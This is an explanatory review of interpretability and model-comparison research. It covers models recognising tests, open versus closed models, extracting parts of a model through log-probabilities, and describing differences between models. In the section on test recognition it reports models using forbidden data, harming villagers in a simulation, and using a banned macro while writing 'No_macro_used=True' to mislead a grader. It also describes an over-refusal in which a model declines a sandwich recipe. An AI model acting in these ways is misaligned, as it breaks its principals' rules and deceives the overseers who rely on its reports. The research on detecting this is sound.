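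Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the tool is most useful earlier in an investigation, when the investigator has only vague ideas about a long conversation. They say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the early signs of Russian. In their measurements, however, the descriptions often contained false details about the text, such as quotations that aren't in it. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several tokens.

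### Models that recognise a test

Some questions have no answer to check against. Developers stage situations in which a model could lie, cheat or blackmail someone, and treat good behaviour as a sign that it is safe. If the model recognises the situation as a test, it may behave differently in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its recognising tests.

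Anthropic looked for evidence in the activations. Features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training, according to the news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes two examples. In one, the model was competing to build an accurate classifier and found user data marked "DO NOT USE". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature for suspicious content suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In the other, the model was managing a mine that was poisoning villagers' water. It normally called the scenario a test and stopped, but with the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production.

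These interventions show that the feature can affect the model's behaviour, but not how much it does so in ordinary runs. To find out, Anthropic examined 1,000 replies that an earlier version of the model gave to 100 staged temptations. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so they explain a small part of why the model behaves well in one run and badly in another.

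The effect of the intervention has more than one possible explanation. A model that is less alert to suspicious content might be less careful with dubious requests, whether or not it thinks they are tests. Anthropic adds that recognising a test could remind the model of its principles without the model planning to deceive the testers, and says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism. Even with these features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved about as well as earlier Claude models, or better.

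The 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros (a kind of automated command), but used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model wrote nothing about doing so.

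No independent record shows how a model interpreted a situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their readings changed as expected. For each of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, they read 50 randomly chosen tokens in every reply and counted the reply as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of replies met this standard in 10 of the evaluations, and in seven of those no reply mentioned a test openly. Two of 50 real coding conversations met it, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic.

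This is good evidence that the readings track something related to tests, but weaker evidence about how the model interpreted the situation. A tool that reacted only to the style of the prompt would also give lower readings for realistic prompts, and steering may show only that the tool can detect a direction the researchers added. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the percentages as probabilities, and their blackmail test illustrates why. The model openly mentioned the possibility of an evaluation more often than the tool detected it, and descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark did not reflect it.

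They also accept that asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test might work. They prefer activations because a follow-up question lets the model reconsider the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model could lie. Both are reasonable grounds for wanting access to the internals, but they did not compare the two methods, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Errors are also harder to identify when nobody planted the behaviour. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* does not call even an implausible description false, such as one that mentions dogs when the model is reading a recipe, because the model might really have represented dogs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend judging these tools by their record on questions that experiments can settle. A developer can also look for evidence outside the activations, as Anthropic did when it searched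 the training data for mistranslated examples.

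## Using open models to learn about closed ones

Karvonen and colleagues traced Gemma's mistake about random numbers to two parameter names by editing only the prompt. This method requires that the same model answer every prompt and that nothing between the user and the model alter the replies. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that users of closed models can rarely be sure of either condition. Open weights therefore matter even to researchers who study only a model's output.

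### Three obstacles to studying closed models

A model's name may not refer to the same model next month. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of whether numbers are prime varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can now repeat the test on either version of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has withdrawn both. OpenAI has since announced in its developer documentation that it would shut down the chat version of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on 10 August 2026.

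Running an open model locally avoids this problem. Researchers who rent one from a hosting company may still face it, although Michaelov and colleagues say such services solve it. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the log-probabilities. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive days and flagged only unusually large shifts.

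The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most of the services they tested were run by companies that host open models, so this doesn't show that open models change more often than closed ones. The cause could have been new software or hardware rather than new weights. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two companies replied that they couldn't share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

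The credit assignment problem is that a user can't tell which part of a closed product is responsible for its behaviour. For example, if a closed service beats an open model on an arithmetic test, it may have a better language model or a hidden calculator. A researcher can still report how well the whole product performs, but not how well its language model does. A developer could solve this by offering the model without the surrounding software, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3.

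The information restriction problem is that text replies leave out much of what a researcher may want to measure. In one test of common sense, a woman on a camping trip has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The model's replies may contain neither word, because its first choice may be something else. Researchers could ask the model which word makes more sense, but this tests its ability to answer questions about sentences, which favours larger models and those with more fine-tuning. Interfaces that return log-probabilities often don't help, because they cover only the few most likely tokens.

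A model's confidence, stated in words, can replace log-probabilities for some purposes. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had language models judge the quality of summaries. In the prompt, Hsiao warned the model that it had been overconfident and told it to argue both sides before deciding. With newer GPT models, these stated scores performed better than scores based on log-probabilities when the criterion was more subjective. They are therefore useful for grading, but they do not measure the probability that the model gives to "leaves".

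### Which questions each kind of model can answer

Michaelov and colleagues summarise their conclusions by the goal of the research:

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Produce solutions that someone can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Sufficient |
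| Compare models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from internals | Insufficient | Sometimes sufficient |

The top two rows cover cases where a single output is enough. For example, whether a mathematical proof is correct doesn't depend on which version of a model wrote it or whether the model had a calculator. Closed products are also the right thing to study when the question is how they affect their users, since studying an open substitute would answer a different question.

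For the next three rows, Michaelov and colleagues say that closed models are adequate only in principle. To solve the versioning problem, a developer would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give credible assurances that it was doing so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that does all of this. Their table describes what a researcher can justify, not how often conclusions about closed models are wrong. A careful study of a closed model may be accurate, but readers have fewer ways to check it.

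Weights are sometimes not enough. If a model does well on a test, the questions may have been in its training data, and a researcher without access to that data may be unable to rule this out. Research on how the data shaped a behaviour often needs the data, copies of the model from several stages of training, or both. Training the same model several times from different random starting points strengthens the conclusions by showing which results depend on chance. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are among the few model families whose developers have published data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights.

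Results can also depend on the hardware and software used to run a model, so two people with the same weights may get slightly different outputs. Michaelov and colleagues recommend reporting these details and keeping a copy of the model.

### Testing an open model as a stand-in

Researchers who follow this advice will mostly study open models, but many of the most widely used models are closed. Attackers have developed prompts on open models that also worked on closed ones, so some findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers can also use an open model to find which parts of a prompt a closed model relies on.

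They compared eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test had 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question. For each question they calculated the log-odds, which is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". A positive number means the model favours "true".

Log-odds are useful because anyone can calculate them from an interface that returns both log-probabilities, and they equal the difference between the model's two scores before softmax. In the toy model with the mushroom question, the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" are −0.31 and −1.31, so the log-odds are 1. The scores are 2 and 1, which also differ by 1. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each, so the difference stays the same. An outsider can therefore measure how far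 the internal state leans towards one answer without seeing the state.

To find out what drives an answer, Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recalculated the log-odds. The effect of a sentence is the log-odds with it minus the log-odds without it. Suppose two models read a passage about a bridge and have to say whether lorries may cross it:

| Sentence removed | Log-odds, model A | Effect, model A | Log-odds, model B | Effect, model B |
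|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | | −4 | |
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| "Heavy vehicles must use the tunnel." | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| "Police fined two lorry drivers in May." | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Both models answer "false" with about 98% confidence, but model A relies mainly on the rule about heavy vehicles, while model B relies mainly on the report about the fines. A researcher who studied A to explain B's answer would identify the wrong sentence as its main basis.

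Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement by r², the square of the correlation between two models' numbers. It is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line prediction from the other's explains. For the three effects in the example, r² is only 0.02. For each pair of models, they calculated one r² from the log-odds on all the passages and another from the effects of up to 27,516 removals. The removals included the question and the instructions as well as sentences from the passage.

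### Agreement on answers and on what drives them

Across all 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. Much of the difference between answers and effects comes from combining two groups of questions, so it is weak evidence that models agree much more on answers than on the reasons for them.

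Suppose that two models have average log-odds of 5 when the correct answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", with random variation of about 1 around each average. Even if this variation is completely unrelated in the two models, r² over all the questions will be about 0.92, because both models separate the two groups. Within either group, it will be zero. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated their calculation for each correct answer separately:

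| Questions | Median r², answers | Median r², effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap narrows or disappears within one class of answer, and it reverses when both models are right. The figure of 0.72 therefore mostly reflects agreement on which statements are true rather than on how confident to be. It can still help in choosing a stand-in, because the pairs that agreed most on answers also tended to agree most on effects.

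The figure for effects is easier to interpret because an effect is a difference, so a model's general lean towards "true" or "false" cancels out. Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement, since even the two noisiest models could have reached an r² of about 0.91. The agreement is not due to chance either, because the median fell from 0.40 to 0.02 when the researchers shuffled the effects among passage sentences in similar positions with the same answers. The median for single words, without shuffling, was only 0.17. An open model is therefore a moderately good guide to which sentences affect another model's answers, but a poor one for individual words.

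A stand-in works well in some cases, though the averages don't show this. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage had the largest effect on GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most on one sentence, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for choosing at random and 63% for choosing the sentence with the most words in common with the question. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where its predictions would be reliable.

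The method did worst when the closed model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one. The two models then had the same most important sentence in only 40% to 49% of the favourable cases, compared with 66% to 80% when they made the same mistake. An open model can therefore help to explain errors it shares with a closed model, but auditors may be most interested in errors peculiar to the closed model.

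These results also illustrate the versioning problem. The effects measured on Gemini were identical across five repeated runs, but their correlation with those measured about two months earlier was 0.925. Google's service had apparently changed in the meantime, and a researcher who ran the test only once would not have known.

### Internal signals that agree but explain little

Chlenski and colleagues could also compare the internals of the open models they ran themselves. They measured attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token, and averaged it over all heads and layers. The median r² between models' averaged attention was 0.90. But one model's attention explained almost none of the effects that removing text had on another, with a median r² of 0.005.

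Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an "access–validity inversion". Measuring attention requires access to the model's internals, and the results look very similar across models, but they are weak evidence of what causes an answer. Removing a sentence measures its effect on the answer directly and requires only log-probabilities. Someone who saw nearly identical attention patterns in two models might wrongly infer that they answer for the same reasons.

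The comparison somewhat understates how well attention predicts the effects, because attention is never negative, while a sentence can push the answer in either direction. Ignoring direction, average attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of the effects. Another internal signal, the distance one model's final state moved when a sentence was removed from the passage, explained about 43% of the variation in the size of the effect on another model's answer.

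The experiment also compares observing a model's internals, by reading its attention, with intervening on its input, by removing a sentence. Chlenski and colleagues did not test interventions on the internals, such as steering, so the inversion is not evidence against those. They used only five open models, and four were Qwen models, which may have made the attention patterns unusually similar.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, also found that internal similarity can be misleading. They gave 14 open models 800 reasoning problems and compared the models' internal states on a scale where 1 means two models arrange the problems the same way. The average similarity was 0.88 in the earlier layers, before a probe could predict whether the answer would be right, and 0.27 in the later ones. This suggests that findings about how a model represents a question will carry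 over to other models better than findings about how it produces an answer. But in a control test, pairs of untrained models scored 0.86, higher than the 0.61 for trained ones, so a high score may have little to do with what models have learned.

Some regularities may hold across models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that developmental milestones were consistent across repeated training runs of the same model and highly correlated across different models, with small differences in timing. Methods can also transfer when findings don't. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have adapted steering and several other tools to models with quite different designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. This makes it less likely that a new architecture would make every existing tool useless, the scenario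 Holtzman and colleagues imagined with the Newformer.

The evidence on stand-ins for closed models remains narrow. Chlenski and colleagues studied only tasks with a fixed set of answers, while most people use language models to write longer text. When a closed model was nearly certain of one answer to a passage, its interface often omitted the other from the list of likely tokens, so the main comparison excluded those cases. The study also excluded Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family because their interfaces did not provide the necessary log-probabilities. The closed models it included are older.

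### What interfaces reveal about the model behind them

Log-probabilities can also expose parts of a closed model directly. Suppose the toy model has a third word, "maybe", with the vector (1, 1). The state (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and 3 for "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the state (0, 3) gives scores of 0, 3 and 3. The score for "maybe" is always the sum of the other two. Someone who collected enough lists of scores would notice that two of the scores determine the third, and could infer that the hidden state consists of two numbers.

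Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but if the state has 2,048 numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. The interfaces they attacked returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers could reconstruct the missing scores by varying these adjustments.

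For less than $20, researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. Finding the size of the state in the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200, and the researchers estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved extracting the last layers in advance and helped confirm the results, and the researchers then deleted the data.

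The recovered layer is correct only up to a change of coordinates. Swapping the two numbers in every state and every word vector of the toy model would leave all its scores the same, so the scores can't reveal the original order. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the outputs can also reveal a narrow bottleneck just beneath the last layer.

This information explains little about the model's behaviour. In the toy model, the attack would recover the vectors for "yes" and "no" but not the steps that turn a question about a mushroom into the state (2, 1). An outsider could also calculate the final state for any prompt, in unknown coordinates, but that state would contain no more information than the full list of scores. The leak is more useful to a competitor who wants to know how large the model is, or to an attacker who wants to steal more of it.

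### Why log-probabilities have become scarcer

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make it harder or more expensive. Preventing copying is therefore one documented reason for restricting what customers can see. Log-probabilities carry other risks for developers. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to reconstruct a prompt, which could include a confidential system prompt.

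The later restrictions are harder to explain. Hsiao lists which models return log-probabilities:

| Models | Most tokens covered at each step |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| All Claude models | None |

Hsiao doesn't report any developer's reasons for these changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, still returned log-probabilities more than a year after Carlini and colleagues published their attack, so Google's later withdrawal was not an immediate response to it. According to an error message quoted in the OpenAI user forum discussion *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It is unclear from the message whether the obstacle is technical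 or a matter of policy.

Withholding log-probabilities also makes a closed model harder to monitor. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to track changes in models, and in tests on five open models their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a small benchmark. But only 23% of the working services they tried on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities.

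Repeated sampling can replace them, but it takes many replies. In the bridge example, removing the sentence about the fines raises model A's log-odds from −4 to −3, so the chance of "true" rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. An outsider who saw only the replies would need about 290 for each version of the prompt before the expected difference was twice its standard error. At that rate, testing the 27,516 removals on one model would take about eight million replies. The results would be comparable only if the outsider knew the temperature.

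## Describing how models differ

Suppose a test of sycophancy has two equal halves. In one, users show a chat model a bad poem, and in the other they dispute an answer that the model got right. One model praises 80% of the poems and abandons 20% of its correct answers, while another praises 20% of the poems and abandons 80% of its correct answers. Both score 50% overall, and people might call both sycophantic, but the first is worse for a poet who wants criticism and the second is worse for a physics student. The word "honest" is similarly imprecise, since a model that rarely makes false statements about itself may still answer confidently when it doesn't know a fact.

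Access to the weights doesn't solve this problem by itself, because anyone who finds a difference inside two models still has to describe it in terms that other people can use. A vocabulary for this purpose has to meet four demands. Its terms should predict what a model will do with new inputs, as a good rule about behaviour does. They should mean the same thing for models with different architectures. Investigators should be able to measure them, and people should be able to understand them. Researchers have tried several kinds of vocabulary, which need different levels of access:

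| Vocabulary | Example of a statement | What it needs from the models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability scales | A has an ability of 4.3 in natural science | Replies |
| Plain language | A gives shorter answers than B | Replies |
| Positions in a statistical space | A is closer to B than to C | Replies |
| Directions in activation space | A's usual state is close to its "calm" direction | Activations |
| Shared sparse features | A has a feature for refusing copyrighted text that B lacks | Activations |

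### Scales of ability and demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) places tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale has a written rubric that defines its levels, from 0 to "5 or more", with examples. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

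A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on another scale. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It got 62% of the relevant questions right, but repeating the hardest ones 500 times in the test would reduce that figure to below 40% without changing its ability. The scales can also explain why a model fails a question. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

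Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 15 models to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The classifiers used these ratings and a rating of how hard the question is to guess. Their average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the prediction from the question's text did as well on familiar kinds of question, but it reached only 0.79 on new tasks and its score fell much more on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The AUROCs for these models in the 2025 paper were 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% may not be the share of correct predictions.

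The scales work for any architecture because they use only a model's answers, and a model's scores don't change when other models are added to the comparison. However, the scales measure success on written questions, so they can't separate the two sycophantic models. Separating them would require propensity scales like those of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, with separate measurements for flattery and for giving way.

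### Differences in plain language

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two automated ways of finding differences between models and describing them in ordinary sentences. Both start with one reply from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The simpler method relies on language models:

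1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google, reads each pair of replies and lists the differences.
2. A clustering program groups similar differences.
3. Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that showed the behaviour in most of the group, and discards the group if that model's share is below 65%.

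The other method runs both sets of replies through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder on that model to find features that are active more often on one set than on the other. Gemini then turns these features into hypotheses. Both methods need only the replies of the models under comparison, so they work on closed models, and the study does not compare different levels of access to those models.

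Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of replies, Gemini picked the one that showed the behaviour more strongly, or neither. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts where Gemini picked a reply, and its accuracy is the share of those picks that came from the predicted model. Earlier work had used a single score equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). That score is 0.1 both for a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, and for one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

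The first comparison was between Qwen 2.5 7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The simpler one described it directly, in a hypothesis that was always right but applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). The autoencoder method mixed it with grammatical details, such as more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm. Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tuned model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

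The second comparison was between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of replies containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The simpler method produced a hypothesis about presenting organised information, while the autoencoder method produced one about the pipe and hyphen characters that draw the tables. The hypotheses averaged 63% accuracy for the simpler method and 72% for the autoencoder method. Both methods averaged over 87% in the comparisons that involved a fine-tuned model, probably because the differences there were less subtle than those between two general releases.

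Across the study, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The simpler method produced more abstract hypotheses, with average ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 in the three comparisons, against 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder.

In the remaining comparison, both methods missed the intended difference, which was that Cywiński and colleagues had trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user was a woman. Both methods instead reported shorter and more repetitive replies, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later judged that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption. They collected 200 replies to each of these from both models, and fewer than 7% of either model's replies assumed a female user. But the assumption appeared when they asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?"

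Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. Better prompts could also have revealed it. Prefilling usually worked for Cywiński and colleagues, although their auditor was already asking about gender. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an automated auditor that looks for differences between two models and checks them. An auditor that chooses its own prompts can follow up a hint, which a fixed set of 1,000 prompts doesn't allow.

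The evidence that internals help describe how models differ is better when one model is a narrowly fine-tuned version of the other, as in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. An earlier post about that work, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, reports that activation differences still reveal the narrow fine-tuning when a fine-tuned chat model is compared with a base model that had no chat training.

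Even finding traces of fine-tuning may not require full access to the weights. *Diff Mining* compares only the scores that a fine-tuned model and its original give to possible next tokens, and it also finds traces of the training in unrelated text. Kempf and colleagues used a related method on the two Gemini versions, comparing log-probabilities to find where they disagreed most. They mainly found formatting differences, such as single or double dollar signs around equations. This may be because a general update leaves less distinctive traces than narrow training.

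### Positions computed from replies

Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe models by their distances from one another. They put the same questions to every model and use an embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar replies get similar lists. For two models with average replies X and Y to m questions, the distance is

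D = ‖X − Y‖ / m,

where ‖X − Y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose there are two questions and each reply becomes a single number. If model A averages (0.9, 0.2), B averages (0.8, 0.2) and C averages (0.1, 0.6), then A is 0.05 from B and about 0.45 from C. A standard procedure, multidimensional scaling, then gives each model a position that preserves these distances as well as possible.

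Helm and colleagues tested the method on 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. Half had trained only on questions about topics such as health and sport, and the rest had also trained on questions about politics, which stood in for sensitive data. The researchers could separate the two groups by the models' positions after asking ten questions about politics, but they needed about 50 to do as well with questions on topics that neither group had trained on. In another test, they predicted the toxicity of each of 58 models from that of its nearest neighbour. With enough prompts, this worked better than using the average toxicity of models related to it by fine-tuning or merging.

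The method doesn't require weights and works for any architecture, but a model's position doesn't describe its behaviour in words. The position is informative about a behaviour only when someone has already measured that behaviour in nearby models. The method also averages replies, so a model that always gives lukewarm reviews could have the same position as one that alternates between praise and scorn.

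### Directions and features inside the models

Researchers can also compare models by how they represent character traits. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait or role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors for 275 roles, including engineer, bard and ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, kept those in which the model played the role, and averaged the activations.

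The numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in another's, so Lu and colleagues compared how the roles were arranged within each model. They found the main axes along which each model's role vectors varied, measured how closely each role aligned with each axis, and correlated the results between models. For the first axis, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Characters such as ghosts and bards were at one end, and consultants, reviewers and the model's usual assistant character were at the other. For the second axis, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with each of them was below 0.61. For the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's axis was almost unrelated to theirs.

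The first axis therefore means nearly the same thing in all three models. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities, so the axis also affects behaviour. The later axes are less suitable for describing the models in common terms.

Lu and colleagues also compared each model's usual activations with vectors for 240 traits. The closest traits included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" for Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" for Llama. These similarities don't measure how often a model's replies show a trait, so only a behavioural test could show whether Llama gives users more patient replies than Gemma does.

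In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. A shared feature has a direction in each model, so it can be used to translate between them. To test this, they took a persona vector for sycophancy from Llama 3.1 8B, found the shared features most similar to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen3 8B. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

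Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss differences between models because a shared feature reduces the error for both at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model alone. In a simulation where they knew the real differences, this method found more of them but usually produced more false positives.

A comparison of Llama and Qwen found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. The researchers expected political features because of earlier research, but they did not expect the feature for copyright refusals that they found in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a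 recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most of the features reserved for one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder from three random starting points, the feature for the Party appeared in all three runs and the one for American exceptionalism in two. They recommend using the method as a first screening, followed by tests of behaviour. They also warn that a feature found only in Qwen shows only that Llama has no matching direction, and that Llama may still have the concept.

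### New words for machine concepts

All of these methods except the statistical one label what they find with existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that those words are inadequate because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. The program may have recognised a kind of position for which players had no name. People can learn some concepts that are new to them. Researchers later extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program, and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

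A familiar label can also hide differences between a model's concept and the human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human idea of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Useful words also have to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. In their view, a full account of a network's computations is too detailed to provide such words, and a list of its inputs and outputs is too shallow.

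Hewitt and colleagues added new words to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words, so the model behaves exactly as before unless a prompt contains one of them. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for replies of a certain length. Gemma never met the length requirement on the test questions with the original wording, but it often did with the new word. Another new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number even after 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

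These two words taught human ideas to a model, while a third was meant to teach people the model's ideas. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own replies and trained a word on the contrast between high and low scores. When they asked for replies that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma scored the replies 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for extremely "not good" ones. Gemma refused the "not good" request about tiramisu, which fits the low scores it usually gives refusals. The word can bring out the model's preferences, but people still have to read the replies to work out what it means.

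Hewitt and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that models will acquire human concepts as they grow. Hewitt and colleagues think that models with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. The second is that a complete map of a model's circuits would explain it. They reply that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without really understanding it. The third is that the best explanation involves as little abstraction as possible, and they reply that nobody would study machine intelligence atom by atom. The last and most serious is that ordinary language can describe any concept at sufficient length. They largely accept this, but consider long descriptions too clumsy to combine into new ideas the way "house" and "boat" combine into "houseboat".

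A follow-up study provides some evidence on this last point. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts in Gemma 3 4B, asked the model to describe what each word meant, and then put the description into the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how far the words and the descriptions each moved the replies from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples, where 100% is a complete match.

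| Concept | New word | Model's description of it |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% |

Without the concept of using "like", the descriptions would average 92% and the new words 90%, so ordinary language did about as well as a new word in most cases. But all seven concepts already had simple English names, so the test doesn't cover the alien concepts that the original argument was about. A later experiment came closer, with a word for replies to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. Training a word for this property controlled it better than giving examples in the prompt, which generally failed.

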